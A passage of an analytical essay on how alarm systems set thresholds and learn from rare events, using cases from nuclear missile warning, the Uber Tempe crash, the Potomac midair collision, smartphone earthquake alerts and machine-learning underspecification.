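Moving the threshold cannot solve that problem, because it reduces one error only by increasing the other. The instruction describes the relationship between detection and false reports as "adjustable" and adds that the potential for false reports can never be eliminated. Reducing both errors at once requires better evidence. Strategic warning therefore relies on "dual phenomenology", detection by both infrared satellites and radar, which takes longer. Hayes doubts that this is enough, because information in a real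 crisis is usually degraded, and he calls it "misleading if not delusional" to build procedures on the assumption that it will be unambiguous.

The two kinds of warning also share equipment. One control station processes data from the infrared satellites and releases it over separate regional and strategic networks. Hayes worries that a regional error could spread to the strategic system within minutes. The instruction does not show how likely that is, and the released copy leaves out the ten measures officials use to evaluate regional warnings.

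In peacetime, a regional crew member must take two separate actions to release a missile report, such as pressing the release button twice. In a crisis or a war, the site commander may reduce this to one. This saves a little time but removes a protection against accidental release when a false report could do the most damage. Launches are more common at such times, so any given detection is more likely to be real, which may justify demanding less evidence. But a report released by accident is no more likely to be true in wartime.

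### The false alarms of June 1980

The checklists that operators follow can also bring judgements about costs into an alarm system. NORAD's computers continually sent the other American command posts a message giving the number of incoming missiles, normally zero, to check that the circuits were working. A faulty 47-cent chip replaced some of the zeros with 2s. Podvig uses declassified documents to reconstruct the resulting false alarms in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023).

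The first error occurred on 28 May, when for about six seconds a display at Strategic Air Command showed 2,020 missiles and one at the Pentagon's alternative command post in Maryland showed 9,000. Nobody convened a conference, but NORAD began a technical investigation. On 3 June the error lasted much longer. The documents disagree on some details. The times below are in US Eastern time and follow Podvig's reconstruction.

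| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:25 am | Strategic Air Command's display shows 2 submarine-launched missiles, then 200 |
| 2:27 | Its duty controller orders bomber and tanker crews to start their engines |
| 2:28 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected an attack |
| 2:29 | The display clears, and the crews shut down their engines but stay on board |
| 2:31 | The same display shows 2,020 land-based missiles |
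| 2:37 | The Pentagon's display shows 200 submarine-launched missiles |
| 2:39 | The Pentagon's duty officer convenes a missile display conference, and soon a display shows 220 land-based missiles that have already landed |
| 2:40 | NORAD assesses the data as false |
| 2:49 | The duty officer raises the call to a threat assessment conference |
| 2:51 | The Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
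| 2:54 | NORAD gives its formal answer, "no" |
| 2:57 | The conference ends, and Strategic Air Command ends its own alert a minute later |

The order to start engines is fairly easy to defend. As Podvig understands the procedures, the duty controller could alert the crews at his own discretion, even on ambiguous data and without waiting for a conference. These rules allowed a threshold close to zero. If losing the bombers on the ground would be a million times as bad as starting their engines unnecessarily, a one-in-a-million probability of attack is enough to justify the order. Hart and Goldwater accepted the decision, and Podvig grants that the crews could easily reverse it.

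It is harder to explain why the incident lasted half an hour and became more serious when NORAD had ruled out an attack within about three minutes. Hart and Goldwater thought the duty officer called the threat assessment conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig finds that explanation far too generous and thinks neither conference should have taken place.

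When the error recurred on 6 June, people already knew that the system produced false displays of incoming missiles, so a new one was much weaker evidence of an attack. Strategic Air Command still sent its crews to their aircraft two minutes after the display showed 2,000 missiles. NORAD formally denied an attack about 90 seconds later, and the conference ended soon after. The bomber alert continued for another 13 minutes.

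Podvig concludes that the assumptions built into procedures matter a great deal. People who expect an attack at any minute will write checklists that reflect that expectation, and he thinks it also affects the judgement meant to correct the checklists. Operators had direct satellite and radar data that showed no attack, but still gave weight to a display of random numbers. The checklist had no option for a display they did not trust, and they apparently did not feel free to invent one.

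Podvig also suggests that the technology, whether old-fashioned or AI, may not matter that much. The events of 1980 support this claim less well than his point about procedures, because the false numbers were visibly inconsistent, whereas a trained system could produce a wrong assessment that was consistent and plausible. Podvig recognises this difficulty when he imagines an AI-generated screen that NORAD might have been unable to explain over the telephone.

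### Deference to machine warnings

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tested how readily people accept a machine's judgement over their own. They compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries. Participants had a few seconds to judge from the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then usually received advice, described as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

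In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's recommendation 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the public. These figures include rounds in which the AI was right. In only the rounds where it was wrong, the estimated rates were about 8% and 18%. Training may explain the difference, but the cadets had also had three more years of exposure to AI, since they took the survey in 2025 and the public took it in 2022.

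The cadets also changed their answers more often when the adviser, human or AI, was described as extensively tested (8.5% of rounds) than when the adviser was described as still being tested (4.6%). Members of the public responded almost equally to both descriptions.

Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, which would make distrust a far more common problem than deference. That figure is doubtful because the analysis seems to include rounds in which people's first answer already agreed with the AI, so they had no reason to change it. The number of rounds analysed is almost exactly the number of all easier rounds with AI advice.

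Nobody's life depended on the answers, and in the easier rounds participants could check the AI's advice against a clear guide, which a missile-warning officer may not have. The experiment also could not test the opposite error, in which people fail to act because the machine has raised no alarm. That error becomes more likely when developers deliberately suppress alarms.

### Delayed braking in Tempe

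On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo, with sensors and software, and an employee sat at the wheel to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board's official report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data.

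The radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 44 mph. She was not at a crosswalk, and Uber's developers had not accounted for jaywalkers. The software never classified her as a pedestrian. It switched her label several times among vehicle, unknown object and bicycle. With each change it discarded her earlier positions, which showed that she was moving across the road. It predicted that she would stay where she was or travel along the neighbouring lane.

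The software did not place her fully in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact. By then, avoiding her required harder braking than Uber allowed. Uber limited deceleration to 7 metres per second squared, about 0.71 g, and its rate of increase to 5 metres per second cubed. In such cases the software suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or until the operator took over. Uber had added this delay because it feared false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. The operator received no alert when the delay began.

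When the one-second period ended, the software still could not prevent the crash without exceeding its limits. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a collision less severe, so it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently. The car was travelling at 39 mph just before it hit the woman.

Uber had reason to worry about false alarms, since an unnecessary emergency stop can cause a rear-end crash. Over the previous 18 months, other drivers had rear-ended its test cars 25 times while the cars were driving themselves, although the NTSB does not say how many of those crashes followed needless braking. The company also relied on the operator to handle real emergencies. If she had been certain to intervene, a missed alarm would have done little harm, and a rule that limited automatic braking would have made sense.

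But she was looking down from about six seconds until one second before impact. Her phone was in the centre console, and her account was streaming a television show. The investigators named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash and faulted Uber for doing too little to prevent such inattention. A few months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one.

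A rough calculation from the recorded speeds shows that removing the delay would have achieved little unless Uber had also allowed harder braking. When the software recognised the emergency, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact and travelling at 43 mph. The police found that it could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road, enough to stop it in about 21 metres. Brakes take a moment to reach full force, so the car might still have hit her, but at a much lower speed. Within Uber's braking limits, it would still have been going at more than 30 mph at the point of impact, even if it had started braking immediately.

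Volvo's simulations also suggest that hard braking, even late, could have saved her. The car came with Volvo's own emergency braking, but Uber disabled it during automated driving because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's walking speed and direction. Its system began braking 1.4 seconds before the original time of impact, only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software had detected the emergency. In 17 variations the car slowed enough for her to walk clear, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph. The simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

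In a simulation Uber ran, the new version of its software, from September 2018, identified the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact, correctly predicted that she would cross, and began braking in time to prevent the crash. By the time Uber resumed road tests that December, it had eliminated the one-second delay. The software could also brake hard to soften an unavoidable collision, and it kept an object's history when its label changed.

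Uber reported no increase in false alarms after removing the delay, but it was then testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop, compared with up to 45 mph before the crash. Its report is therefore weak evidence about how often the new settings would cause needless braking in faster traffic. The simulations can't be used to estimate this either, because they replay a case in which braking was the right decision.

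### Suppressed commands over Washington

Uber's software delayed its response to an emergency, whereas TCAS II, the collision-avoidance system on most large airliners, withholds its most important commands when the aircraft is close to the ground. On 29 January 2025, a regional jet approaching Reagan National Airport in Washington collided with a US Army helicopter, killing all 67 people on board the two aircraft. The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) covers many failures, including the design of the helicopter route and heavy reliance on pilots to see and avoid each other.

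TCAS II gives two levels of warning. A traffic advisory, announced as "Traffic, traffic", prompts the pilots to look for another aircraft. A resolution advisory is an instruction to climb or descend, which they must follow at once. Under Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance, which the airline had adopted, pilots must not manoeuvre on a traffic advisory alone (NTSB, 2026).

Wagner (2026) reports in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* that TCAS II withholds resolution advisories below 900 feet above the ground when the aircraft is descending and below 1,100 feet when it is climbing. These limits are a compromise to reduce nuisance alerts. Near airports, pilots often keep apart by sight and pass closer than they otherwise would, and TCAS II does not take this into account.

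The jet's crew received a traffic advisory 19 seconds before the collision. As designed, the system gave no command to climb or descend, because the jet was already below the limit. The FAA estimates that a pilot needs about 12.5 seconds to spot an approaching aircraft, recognise the danger and get out of the way. That left the crew about six seconds to spare, and the spoken advisory did not tell them where to look.

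Under the cost rule, an altitude limit works like a threshold that no probability can exceed. Frequent nuisance alerts justify a higher threshold near the ground, but even a very high one would let the system act on overwhelming evidence of a collision. A fixed limit, however, is simple and easy to predict. Anyone who knew the jet's height could have predicted that its crew would get no command, however close the helicopter came.

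The helicopter had no TCAS, but its crew had tablets running a navigation app that could have displayed a warning 48 seconds before the collision. The app gives spoken alerts only above 250 feet, and the helicopter was then nine feet above that limit. But the crew could not have heard a spoken alert, because their helmets were not equipped to receive sound from the tablets. Other pilots in the unit told investigators that they did not watch the tablets on these low routes because flying took too much of their attention.

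MIT Lincoln Laboratory simulated the encounter at least 100 times for each of several settings, varying the errors in the aircraft's measured positions. It counted how often the aircraft came within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically, because the simulation did not model their size and so could not show whether they would have collided. When TCAS II could issue commands down to 300 feet, the risk of such a near-collision fell by more than 65%.

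The laboratory also tested ACAS Xa, a newer system described in a later section. With its standard settings, it would have issued its traffic advisory eight seconds earlier than TCAS II, but it would still have given no command because it has the same altitude limits. With commands allowed down to 300 feet, it reduced the risk by more than 90%. A related system for helicopters, still under development, reduced the risk by more than half when the simulated helicopter carried it, with no change to the jet's limits.

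All these results assume that pilots obey every first command within five seconds, and they describe a single encounter in which a command was needed. Lower limits would apply to every landing, including the many in which pilots already have each other in sight and don't need a sudden order to climb. The NTSB does not estimate how many extra false commands a 300-foot limit would produce. The simulations therefore show the misses that the present limit can cause, but not whether 300 feet would be better.

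## Training data for events that almost never happen

A trained system learns from examples how likely a threat is, given a particular reading. When a threat has rarely or never occurred, developers have to find substitutes for the missing examples.

### Where the examples come from

In missile warning, the closest substitute for a real attack is a test launch, because sensors record a real rocket and analysts know afterwards what it was. But most tests involve one or two missiles from a handful of ranges, and a country that tests its own missiles learns little about what another country's would look like. Satellites also record events such as space launches and missiles fired in regional wars. These are much more common, but they don't show how a mass attack on North America would look to the sensors.

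Simulation can supply some of the missing data. Space Systems Command's *ASSET Powers the Future of Physics-Based Data Simulation* explains that real data are often limited, especially for future threats. The US Space Force uses a program named ASSET, which began in 2015 as a tool for student research at the Air Force Institute of Technology. It uses physics to compute the image that an infrared or visible-light camera would record of a scene, including blur and sensor flaws. The labels on simulated images are also certain, because the developers put any missiles there themselves.

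The best public evidence for ASSET comes from a wide-view infrared sensor launched in 2022. Developers built and tuned its processing software on simulated images before launch. When real data arrived, the software needed "only minimal adjustments", which saved more than six months. This suggests the simulated images resembled the real ones in most respects. However, the account comes from the command that funds much of ASSET, and it does not include how many real launches the software detected or missed.

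A simulator's accuracy on ordinary scenes is also weak evidence of its accuracy on rare ones. A physics-based simulator could reproduce the glare that misled the Soviet satellites in 1983, but only if its programmers had included mirror-like reflection from clouds and someone had run the right combination of sun, cloud and satellite positions. Developers also decide how many simulated missiles to launch, from where and in what order, so the training data contain their assumptions about how an enemy would attack.

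SIPRI (2024) lists a lack of good-quality data among the factors that could slow the adoption of newer AI in nuclear forces, and describes missile early warning as relying on rule-based software. Hand-written rules still require examples, because engineers have to choose numbers such as how many seconds of data to use, and they usually do this by checking the results against past events.

### Rebalancing the training data

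Even when training data includes real examples of a rare threat, they make up a tiny share of it. At a ratio of 1 to 1,200, for example, 100,000 satellite tracks would include about 83 real missiles. A classifier that rejects every track would almost always be right, so learning to detect missiles would barely lower its error rate. Developers often oversample, repeating the rare examples until the two classes are about equal in size. Weighting each error on a real missile 1,200 times as heavily in training has nearly the same effect.

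Copying 83 launches 1,200 times yields almost 100,000 examples but no new information. The classifier may learn accidental details of those 83, and two classifiers that fit them equally well may disagree about the next launch. The alternative is to discard harmless tracks until only 83 remain, but harmless tracks that closely resemble a missile are rare too. If there are 50 of them among the 99,917 harmless tracks, a random sample of 83 has only about a 4% chance of including any of them.

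Rebalancing also changes what the classifier's output means. Suppose it learned from equal numbers of threats and non-threats and assigns a signal a 99% probability of being a threat. The odds are 99 to 1. Because the odds in the training data were even, the likelihood ratio of the signal must be 99. In use, the odds before the signal are 1 to 1,200. The correction is

odds in use = classifier's odds × (odds of a threat in use ÷ odds of a threat in training)

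which here gives 99 × (1/1,200 ÷ 1) = 0.0825. Dividing 0.0825 by 1.0825 converts these odds to a probability of about 7.6%.

The table applies the same correction to other outputs and to a crisis in which real threats are ten times as common.

| Output after balanced training | Probability at 1 threat per 1,200 non-threats | Probability at 1 per 120 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.7% | 7.0% |
| 99% | 7.6% | 45% |
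| 99.9% | 45% | 89% |
| 99.99% | 89% | 98.8% |

A signal at 7.6% would still set off the previous section's shelter alarm, which has a threshold of 1%. Instead of correcting the outputs, developers could raise the threshold to about 92.4%, the output that corresponds to a corrected probability of 1%. If they forgot to do either, the alarm would sound at an output of 1%, when the chance of a real threat is about 1 in 119,000.

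The formula assumes that the classifier was calibrated on the training mix. Almost all the useful outputs lie close to 100%, where a small calibration error greatly changes the corrected probability. If the output for the signal should have been 98% instead of 99%, the corrected probability falls from 7.6% to 3.9%. Checking calibration to within one percentage point near 100% takes many examples, and the developers rebalanced the data because they had few.

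The formula also assumes that only the base rate differs between training and use. Threats and harmless events must each produce a given reading at the same rate in use as in training. Suppose the training data contained too few sunlit clouds, so that harmless events produce this signal ten times as often in use. The true likelihood ratio is then 9.9, and the probability is 0.8%. Adjusting for the base rate cannot reveal that error. The formula also requires a known base rate, and the base rate of nuclear attacks is not known.

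### The labelling experiment

People usually label recorded data. They tend to overlook targets they rarely encounter, an effect psychologists have found in airport baggage screening and in reading medical images. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, tested whether this effect changes the labels used to train AI, and whether the trained models make the same mistakes.

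One field experiment used DiagnosUs, an app on which people compete for small cash prizes by labelling medical images. The 290 participants examined white blood cells for blasts, which are immature cells that can indicate leukaemia. Two thirds of the images were unlabelled, and in every group 20% of these showed blasts. On the other third, participants learned the correct answer after responding, and their scores on these images determined the prizes.

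The researchers randomly divided the app's users into four groups. Blasts appeared in 20% of the feedback images for two groups, as in the unlabelled work, and in 50% for the other two. Within each pair, one group answered yes or no and the other gave a probability.

When blasts made up 20% of the feedback, individual participants missed between 35% and 40% of the blasts in the unlabelled images. Raising the share to 50% reduced misses but increased false alarms, which brought the two error rates much closer together. The unlabelled images contained the same share of blasts in both cases, so the feedback alone had changed how readily people answered yes.

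Companies often collect several labels for each image in the hope that individual mistakes will cancel out. Epping and colleagues combined nine yes-or-no answers per image. In the group with 20% feedback, the combined labels still missed 28% of blasts. Neural networks trained on those labels missed 24% when tested on new images with known answers. The networks reproduced most of the labels' error. They may have missed slightly fewer blasts because a network fits a pattern across many images, which smooths over some isolated mistakes.

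Adding more labellers can make the labels worse. If only 40% of labellers recognise a particular blast and they answer independently, a majority vote among three of them is right 35% of the time, and among seven only 29%. Epping and colleagues found signs of this in data from an earlier laboratory experiment. When 10% of the images showed blasts, individual students missed 51% of the blasts on average, and majority votes missed slightly more. That 10% share is about 120 times the share of real missiles among satellite tracks.

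Asking for probabilities helped, because an unsure labeller could answer 40% instead of no. The largest improvement came from adjusting these answers against the images with known labels, using the formula

log-odds after = α × log-odds before + β

where the log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, and α and β are the values that best fit the known answers. The base-rate correction above is a special case, with α equal to 1 and β equal to the logarithm of the ratio between the two base rates. Applied to each person separately, the adjustment raised individual misses to about 60% in the group with 20% feedback. The averages of these adjusted answers were far too low: of the images with an average between 29% and 43%, about three quarters really showed blasts. A second adjustment, applied to the averages, reduced the misses to about 9% with about 3% false alarms.

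That method depends on a supply of real positives with known answers. The experiment had 116 of them for feedback, but no comparable set exists for nuclear attacks. One other reason for caution is that the researchers made healthy cells more common by rotating the same images, so the negatives were less varied than in a real hospital. Another is that two of the researchers, including Epping, work for Centaur Labs, the company behind DiagnosUs.

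Some of the caution that Epping and colleagues call bias is reasonable. If blasts are rare and the prize depends on accuracy, answering no to a doubtful image is often the better choice. But the label then reflects a judgement about how common blasts are as well as what the image shows. If developers later lower the model's probabilities because blasts are rare, they count that rarity twice.

### The pneumonia model

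An accurate label can still record the wrong thing. In the 1990s, American researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. Rich Caruana, who had worked on the project, and his colleagues described one of these models in 2015. It produced readable rules, including one in which asthma lowered a pneumonia patient's risk of death.

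Patients with both asthma and pneumonia really did die less often than other pneumonia patients, because they usually went straight to intensive care and the treatment there was so effective. The hospitals needed to know which patients would be in danger without that treatment, but the label recorded only who died after it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that pneumonia kills 10% of patients without asthma, 20% of asthma patients who stay at home, and 5% of asthma patients who get intensive care. The recorded death rate for asthma patients is about 5%, because nearly all of them got intensive care. A model trained on these records will rate asthma patients as the safer group. If a hospital uses the model to decide whom to send home, the asthma patients it sends home will face a 20% risk of death. Tests on past records would not reveal the problem, since nearly all the asthma patients in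 those records also got intensive care.

The project's most accurate model was a neural network, with an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for a simpler statistical model. The team decided not to use the network on patients because it had learned from the same records and nobody could inspect it for other patterns of this kind. Caruana and colleagues later built a model of similar accuracy that shows the effect of each feature separately, so a doctor can find the asthma effect and remove it. Doctors can correct a pattern this way only if someone recognises that it is wrong. Deleting asthma from the inputs is less reliable, because a model may infer it from other features.

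Alarm systems can produce the same kind of misleading record. If pilots avoid a collision because they saw the other aircraft in time, the flight data show two aircraft passing safely, and a classifier trained on that outcome may learn that such encounters are harmless. A filter that hides doubtful satellite tracks from operators creates a related problem. If operators label only the tracks they see, the next training set will omit any real missiles the filter wrongly hid.

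### Google's alerts in the 2023 Turkey earthquake

Earthquake warnings have more trustworthy labels because seismometers measure an earthquake's strength regardless of how people responded to it. But very large earthquakes are rare, and a system that works on ordinary ones can fail badly on them.

Google's Android Earthquake Alerts uses the motion sensors in ordinary phones. When a stationary phone detects sudden shaking, it sends a report and its approximate location to Google's servers. If enough phones report a matching pattern, the software estimates the earthquake's position and magnitude, then uses these to calculate how far each level of shaking will reach. A "Be Aware" alert for weak shaking looks like an ordinary notification. A "Take Action" alert for moderate or stronger shaking fills the screen and makes a loud sound even if the phone is on silent.

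At 4:17 am on 6 February 2023, a magnitude 7.8 earthquake struck south-east Turkey. That earthquake and another later the same day killed more than 55,000 people. About seven seconds after the first earthquake began, Google's software estimated its magnitude at 4.5, and the estimate never rose above 4.9, according to Neowin's *Google's Android earthquake alerts missed key warnings in Turkey's deadly quakes*. Even the 4.9 estimate was 2.9 too low. Because magnitude is a logarithmic scale, that is an error of about 800 times in the size of the ground motion and more than 20,000 times in energy.

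The BBC's *Google failed to warn 10 million of Turkey earthquake severity* reports that the system sent "Take Action" alerts to 469 phones. About half a million phones received a weaker alert, which would not have woken people whose phones were on silent. For the second earthquake, of magnitude 7.5, the system's estimate reached 6.3, and 8,158 phones received the "Take Action" alert. Google told the BBC in 2023 that the system had "performed well". Google's researchers described the failure in a 2025 article in *Science*.

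The Decoder's *Google waited over two years to admit its earthquake alerts failed* gives three causes for the failure. The software analysed too short a stretch of data, it included too many phones with unreliable readings, and vibrations from the weaker alerts disturbed the phones' sensors as they measured the earthquake. The software was tuned to stop updating its estimate after 10 seconds, which is long enough for a small earthquake, but a magnitude 7.8 earthquake can keep growing for more than a minute. The seismologist Mostafa Mousavi, who helped develop the system, explains in an interview by Simon (2026), *The smartphone system that detected seismic activity and saved lives in Venezuela*, that the final magnitude is hard to estimate until the fault has finished breaking.

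Google's researchers extended the limit to 30 seconds, made the software more selective about which phones it used, and stopped the weaker alerts from making phones vibrate. They reran the revised system on data from the first earthquake. The magnitude estimate began at 4.6 after 6.3 seconds, almost as low as before, but reached 7.4 after 24 seconds. With these changes, 10 million phones would have received "Take Action" alerts, with up to 35 seconds of warning, and another 67 million would have received the weaker alert.

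Both data and tuning were therefore at fault, but tuning seems to have mattered more. If the rerun used the phones' original recordings, as seems likely, they contained enough information for a much better estimate, but the original software failed to use it. The vibration is harder to classify. It spoiled the data, but the alerts caused it, so recordings made before the system began sending alerts would not have included it.

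Results from another phone network support the view that the sensors were good enough. *Smartphones enabled up to 58 s strong-shaking warning* reports that Earthquake Network, an app that people choose to install, enabled up to 58 seconds of warning before strong shaking in the same earthquake. Seismometer networks can also underestimate magnitude at first. *ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System performance* reports that ShakeAlert, the US Geological Survey (USGS) seismometer network on the West Coast, initially estimated a magnitude of 5.6 for a magnitude 7.0 earthquake in December 2024, which began off California with few stations nearby.

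Google's system used conventional signal-processing rules, not a trained classifier, but its engineers still had to choose the 10-second limit. Google began sending these alerts in Turkey only in June 2021, so its records from before the disaster probably contained very few earthquakes of this size. Google told the BBC that every such system struggles with "tuning algorithms for large magnitude events".

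The rerun is weaker evidence than it looks because the researchers already knew the right answer and chose the changes to correct this particular failure. Even at its best, the new estimate came too late for many people. Strong shaking travels at 3 to 3.5 kilometres per second, so after 24 seconds it would already have reached places 70 to 85 kilometres away.

### Later earthquakes

The magnitude 6.2 earthquake that struck under the Sea of Marmara, near Istanbul, in April 2025 is a fairer test because it was not used in the revision. Mousavi, Robertson and colleagues (2026), nearly all of whom work for Google, analyse it in *Performance and User Response of Android's Smartphone-Based Alerts*. They calculate that 90% of the people in the area of at least weak shaking could have received a correct alert in time, and that only about 1% of the population was alerted unnecessarily.

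Those figures describe the weaker alert. The software's magnitude estimate had stopped rising at 6.04, so the area it marked for the stronger "Take Action" alert was too small and lay mostly at sea. About 8 million people experienced at least moderate shaking. Only about 1% of them could have received the stronger alert, and for them it came 7 to 18 seconds after that shaking arrived. An error of less than 0.2 in magnitude had little effect on the weaker alert but caused the stronger one to fail almost completely. Mousavi and colleagues acknowledge that the weaker alerts would not have woken most people at night.

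The alerts may also have affected the next measurement. The system estimated the magnitude of an aftershock two minutes later at 4.13, below its alert threshold of 4.5, while Turkish agencies estimated it at 4.7 and 5.9. Mousavi and colleagues suggest that people had picked up their phones after the first alert, leaving fewer phones still enough to detect shaking. Vibrations from the main earthquake also overlapped with those from the aftershock.

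*Android Earthquake Alerts* (Stogaitis, 2025), an article on Google's research blog, reports that the median error of the system's first magnitude estimate fell from 0.50 to 0.25 over three years. The median would barely change if one estimate in a thousand were wrong by 2.9, as in Turkey, so it cannot show how the system handles the largest earthquakes. The article does not mention the 2023 failure. Mousavi and colleagues are more careful and warn against judging the system by one success. They call magnitude 6.2 a "sweet spot", large enough to trigger widespread alerts but below the level of about 7 at which rapid estimates tend to stop rising too soon.

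Two earthquakes above that level struck Venezuela on 24 June 2026, the first of magnitude 7.2 and the second, about 39 seconds later, of magnitude 7.5. Google's system sent 11.4 million alerts, nearly 1.4 million of them "Take Action" alerts. Google said that the system had treated the overlapping waves as one large event (The Next Web's *Google earthquake alerts warned 11.4M before Venezuela's quakes* (2026)). This time the system clearly recognised a dangerous earthquake, but how well it performed is less certain because neither Simon nor The Next Web reports how many people experienced strong shaking without receiving a "Take Action" alert.

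### The false alert in Nevada

On 4 December 2025, ShakeAlert made the opposite error and sent phones a warning of a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, when no earthquake had occurred. Its operations leader, Robert de Groot, told the San Francisco broadcaster KQED that this was the system's first "through and through" false alert.

Preliminary findings in USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026) trace the false alert to five seismometers near the California-Nevada border. Three sent false readings because of a communications fault between Reno and the processing centres. A fourth was broken, and a fifth, in a city, picked up local noise. The software classified the combined readings as an earthquake.

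ShakeAlert requires data from at least four sensors, spaced about 20 kilometres apart, before it issues an alert (Fox 5 DC's *USGS deletes 5.9 quake in Nevada from its website*). The spacing protects against false alerts from a passing truck, which would shake only one sensor. But a communications fault affected three sensors at once, and two unrelated false readings brought the total to five, one more than the minimum.

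Google's software underestimated a real earthquake that was larger than almost any it had processed before. ShakeAlert's engineers, by contrast, had anticipated these kinds of false readings and built safeguards against them, but the safeguards failed when several occurred together. The engineers would have needed examples of equipment faults occurring together, which they could create by deliberately corrupting recorded data. More recordings of real earthquakes would not have helped. USGS is now changing how ShakeAlert recognises false triggers. It cannot simply require more stations or wait for more data, because either would delay warnings of real earthquakes.

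## How far training data predicts a response to an unseen case

Developers who know every example a system learned from may still be unable to predict how it will respond to an event unlike any of them. People who write about nuclear warning often overlook this when they infer from the likely training data what an AI would have done in past crises, especially in Stanislav Petrov's place in September 1983, when a Soviet satellite system reported five missiles that did not exist.

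### An AI in Petrov's place

Michael O'Hanlon argues in Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* that an AI trained on Cold War doctrines and procedures might have launched nuclear weapons. In 1962 nearly all of President Kennedy's advisers recommended air strikes on Soviet positions in Cuba, so a system trained on the prevailing view might have recommended them too. In Petrov's case, in 1983, O'Hanlon thinks an AI-run control centre would probably have taken the five missiles for an attack on the Soviet leadership, or misread them in some other way. In November of that year, Soviet forces readied real warheads during a NATO exercise called Able Archer, and the US general Leonard Perroots advised against a matching response. O'Hanlon expects that an AI trained on standard procedures would have recommended at least a nuclear alert. But he calls it "anyone's guess" whether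 an AI would have reached Petrov's conclusion, and he allows that a very good one might have shown more restraint than some people.

Sankaran (2019), in *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control*, proposes an algorithm that would do what Petrov did. It would look for evidence that an alert is false and present it to frightened decision-makers. Sankaran notes that Petrov and Perroots both acted on instinct, and that a presidential advisory board later called Perroots's decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed". He suggests training the algorithm on past false alerts and warning-system failures.

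O'Hanlon and Sankaran could both be right, because O'Hanlon is worried about a machine with the authority to launch and Sankaran describes an adviser. But both expect the training data to determine how the system behaves, and neither set of data would. O'Hanlon assumes that Soviet doctrine called for immediate retaliation, but on Podvig's account, Soviet commanders would have waited for nuclear explosions on their own soil. O'Hanlon's Brookings article also notes that both superpowers planned for massive first strikes, which is why Petrov doubted a report of only five missiles. An AI could have learned the same reason for doubt from the doctrine that O'Hanlon thinks would have led it to launch.

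Sankaran's training set contains no real attacks, so a classifier trained on it alone would learn to call every alert false. Developers would have to add simulated attacks, and the assumptions built into those simulations would become part of the training data.

To judge either claim, a forecaster would need to know:

- whether the system classifies detections, advises an officer or can order a launch
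- what information it receives, and at what point in the crisis
- which examples it learned from, and how its developers labelled small attacks
- how heavily training penalised false alarms and misses, and what base rate it assumed
- how the training procedure settles cases that the examples leave open

Even the developers may be unable to predict how a system will respond to a case missing from its training data, because the response can depend on technical choices that seem unrelated to nuclear war.

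### Two rules that fit the same examples

Suppose developers in 1982 train a classifier on a single feature, the number of launches detected. Every false alarm in their records involved one detection, and every simulated attack involved 20 or more. Any threshold between 1 and 20 fits all these examples. The training procedure puts the threshold halfway between the false alarms and the smallest simulated attack, as some standard methods do.

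The midpoint between 1 and 20 is 10.5 on a linear scale. Engineers often use the logarithm of a count that varies widely, which moves the midpoint to √(1 × 20), or about 4.5.

| Case | Launches detected | Correct response | Rule using the count | Rule using the logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past false alarms | 1 | Silence | Silence | Silence |
| Simulated attacks | 20 or more | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm |
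| September 1983 | 5 | Silence | Silence | Alarm |

Both rules classify every training case correctly, and would do the same for any test case from the same sources. Someone who had studied all the data could not predict the response to five launches without also knowing whether the rule used the logarithm. Thousands more examples with one launch or 20 would make no difference. A few examples with five launches would determine the response, but to label them, the developers would have to decide whether they agreed with Petrov about American strategy.

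### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) gave this problem its usual name in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training process is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on test data from the same source as the training data. Which model the developers get may depend on arbitrary details such as the random seed, a number that determines a network's random starting values and the order of its training examples.

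A team mostly from Google trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. They tested each one on ordinary photographs, distorted versions of them, and new pictures of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings.

| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across the 50 models |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
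| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Familiar objects in unusual settings | 25.9% | 0.2 points |

The models differed more than 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. Their small differences on the ordinary test did not reliably predict which would perform best on distorted images.

The result for unusual settings is the most relevant to rare alarms. All the models had nearly the same accuracy on these images, but any two gave different answers to 51% of them on average, compared with about 25% for ordinary photographs of the same kinds of object. A developer who had tested one model could have predicted the next one's failure rate quite well, but not its answer to a particular image. This limits predictions about an alarm system, because what matters is its answer when the one event it was built for occurs.

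Much more training data reduced the problem but did not remove it. D'Amour and colleagues repeated the experiment with 30 larger models first trained on 300 million images. Two of these models disagreed on 25% of the images with unusual settings and on 9% of comparable ordinary images.

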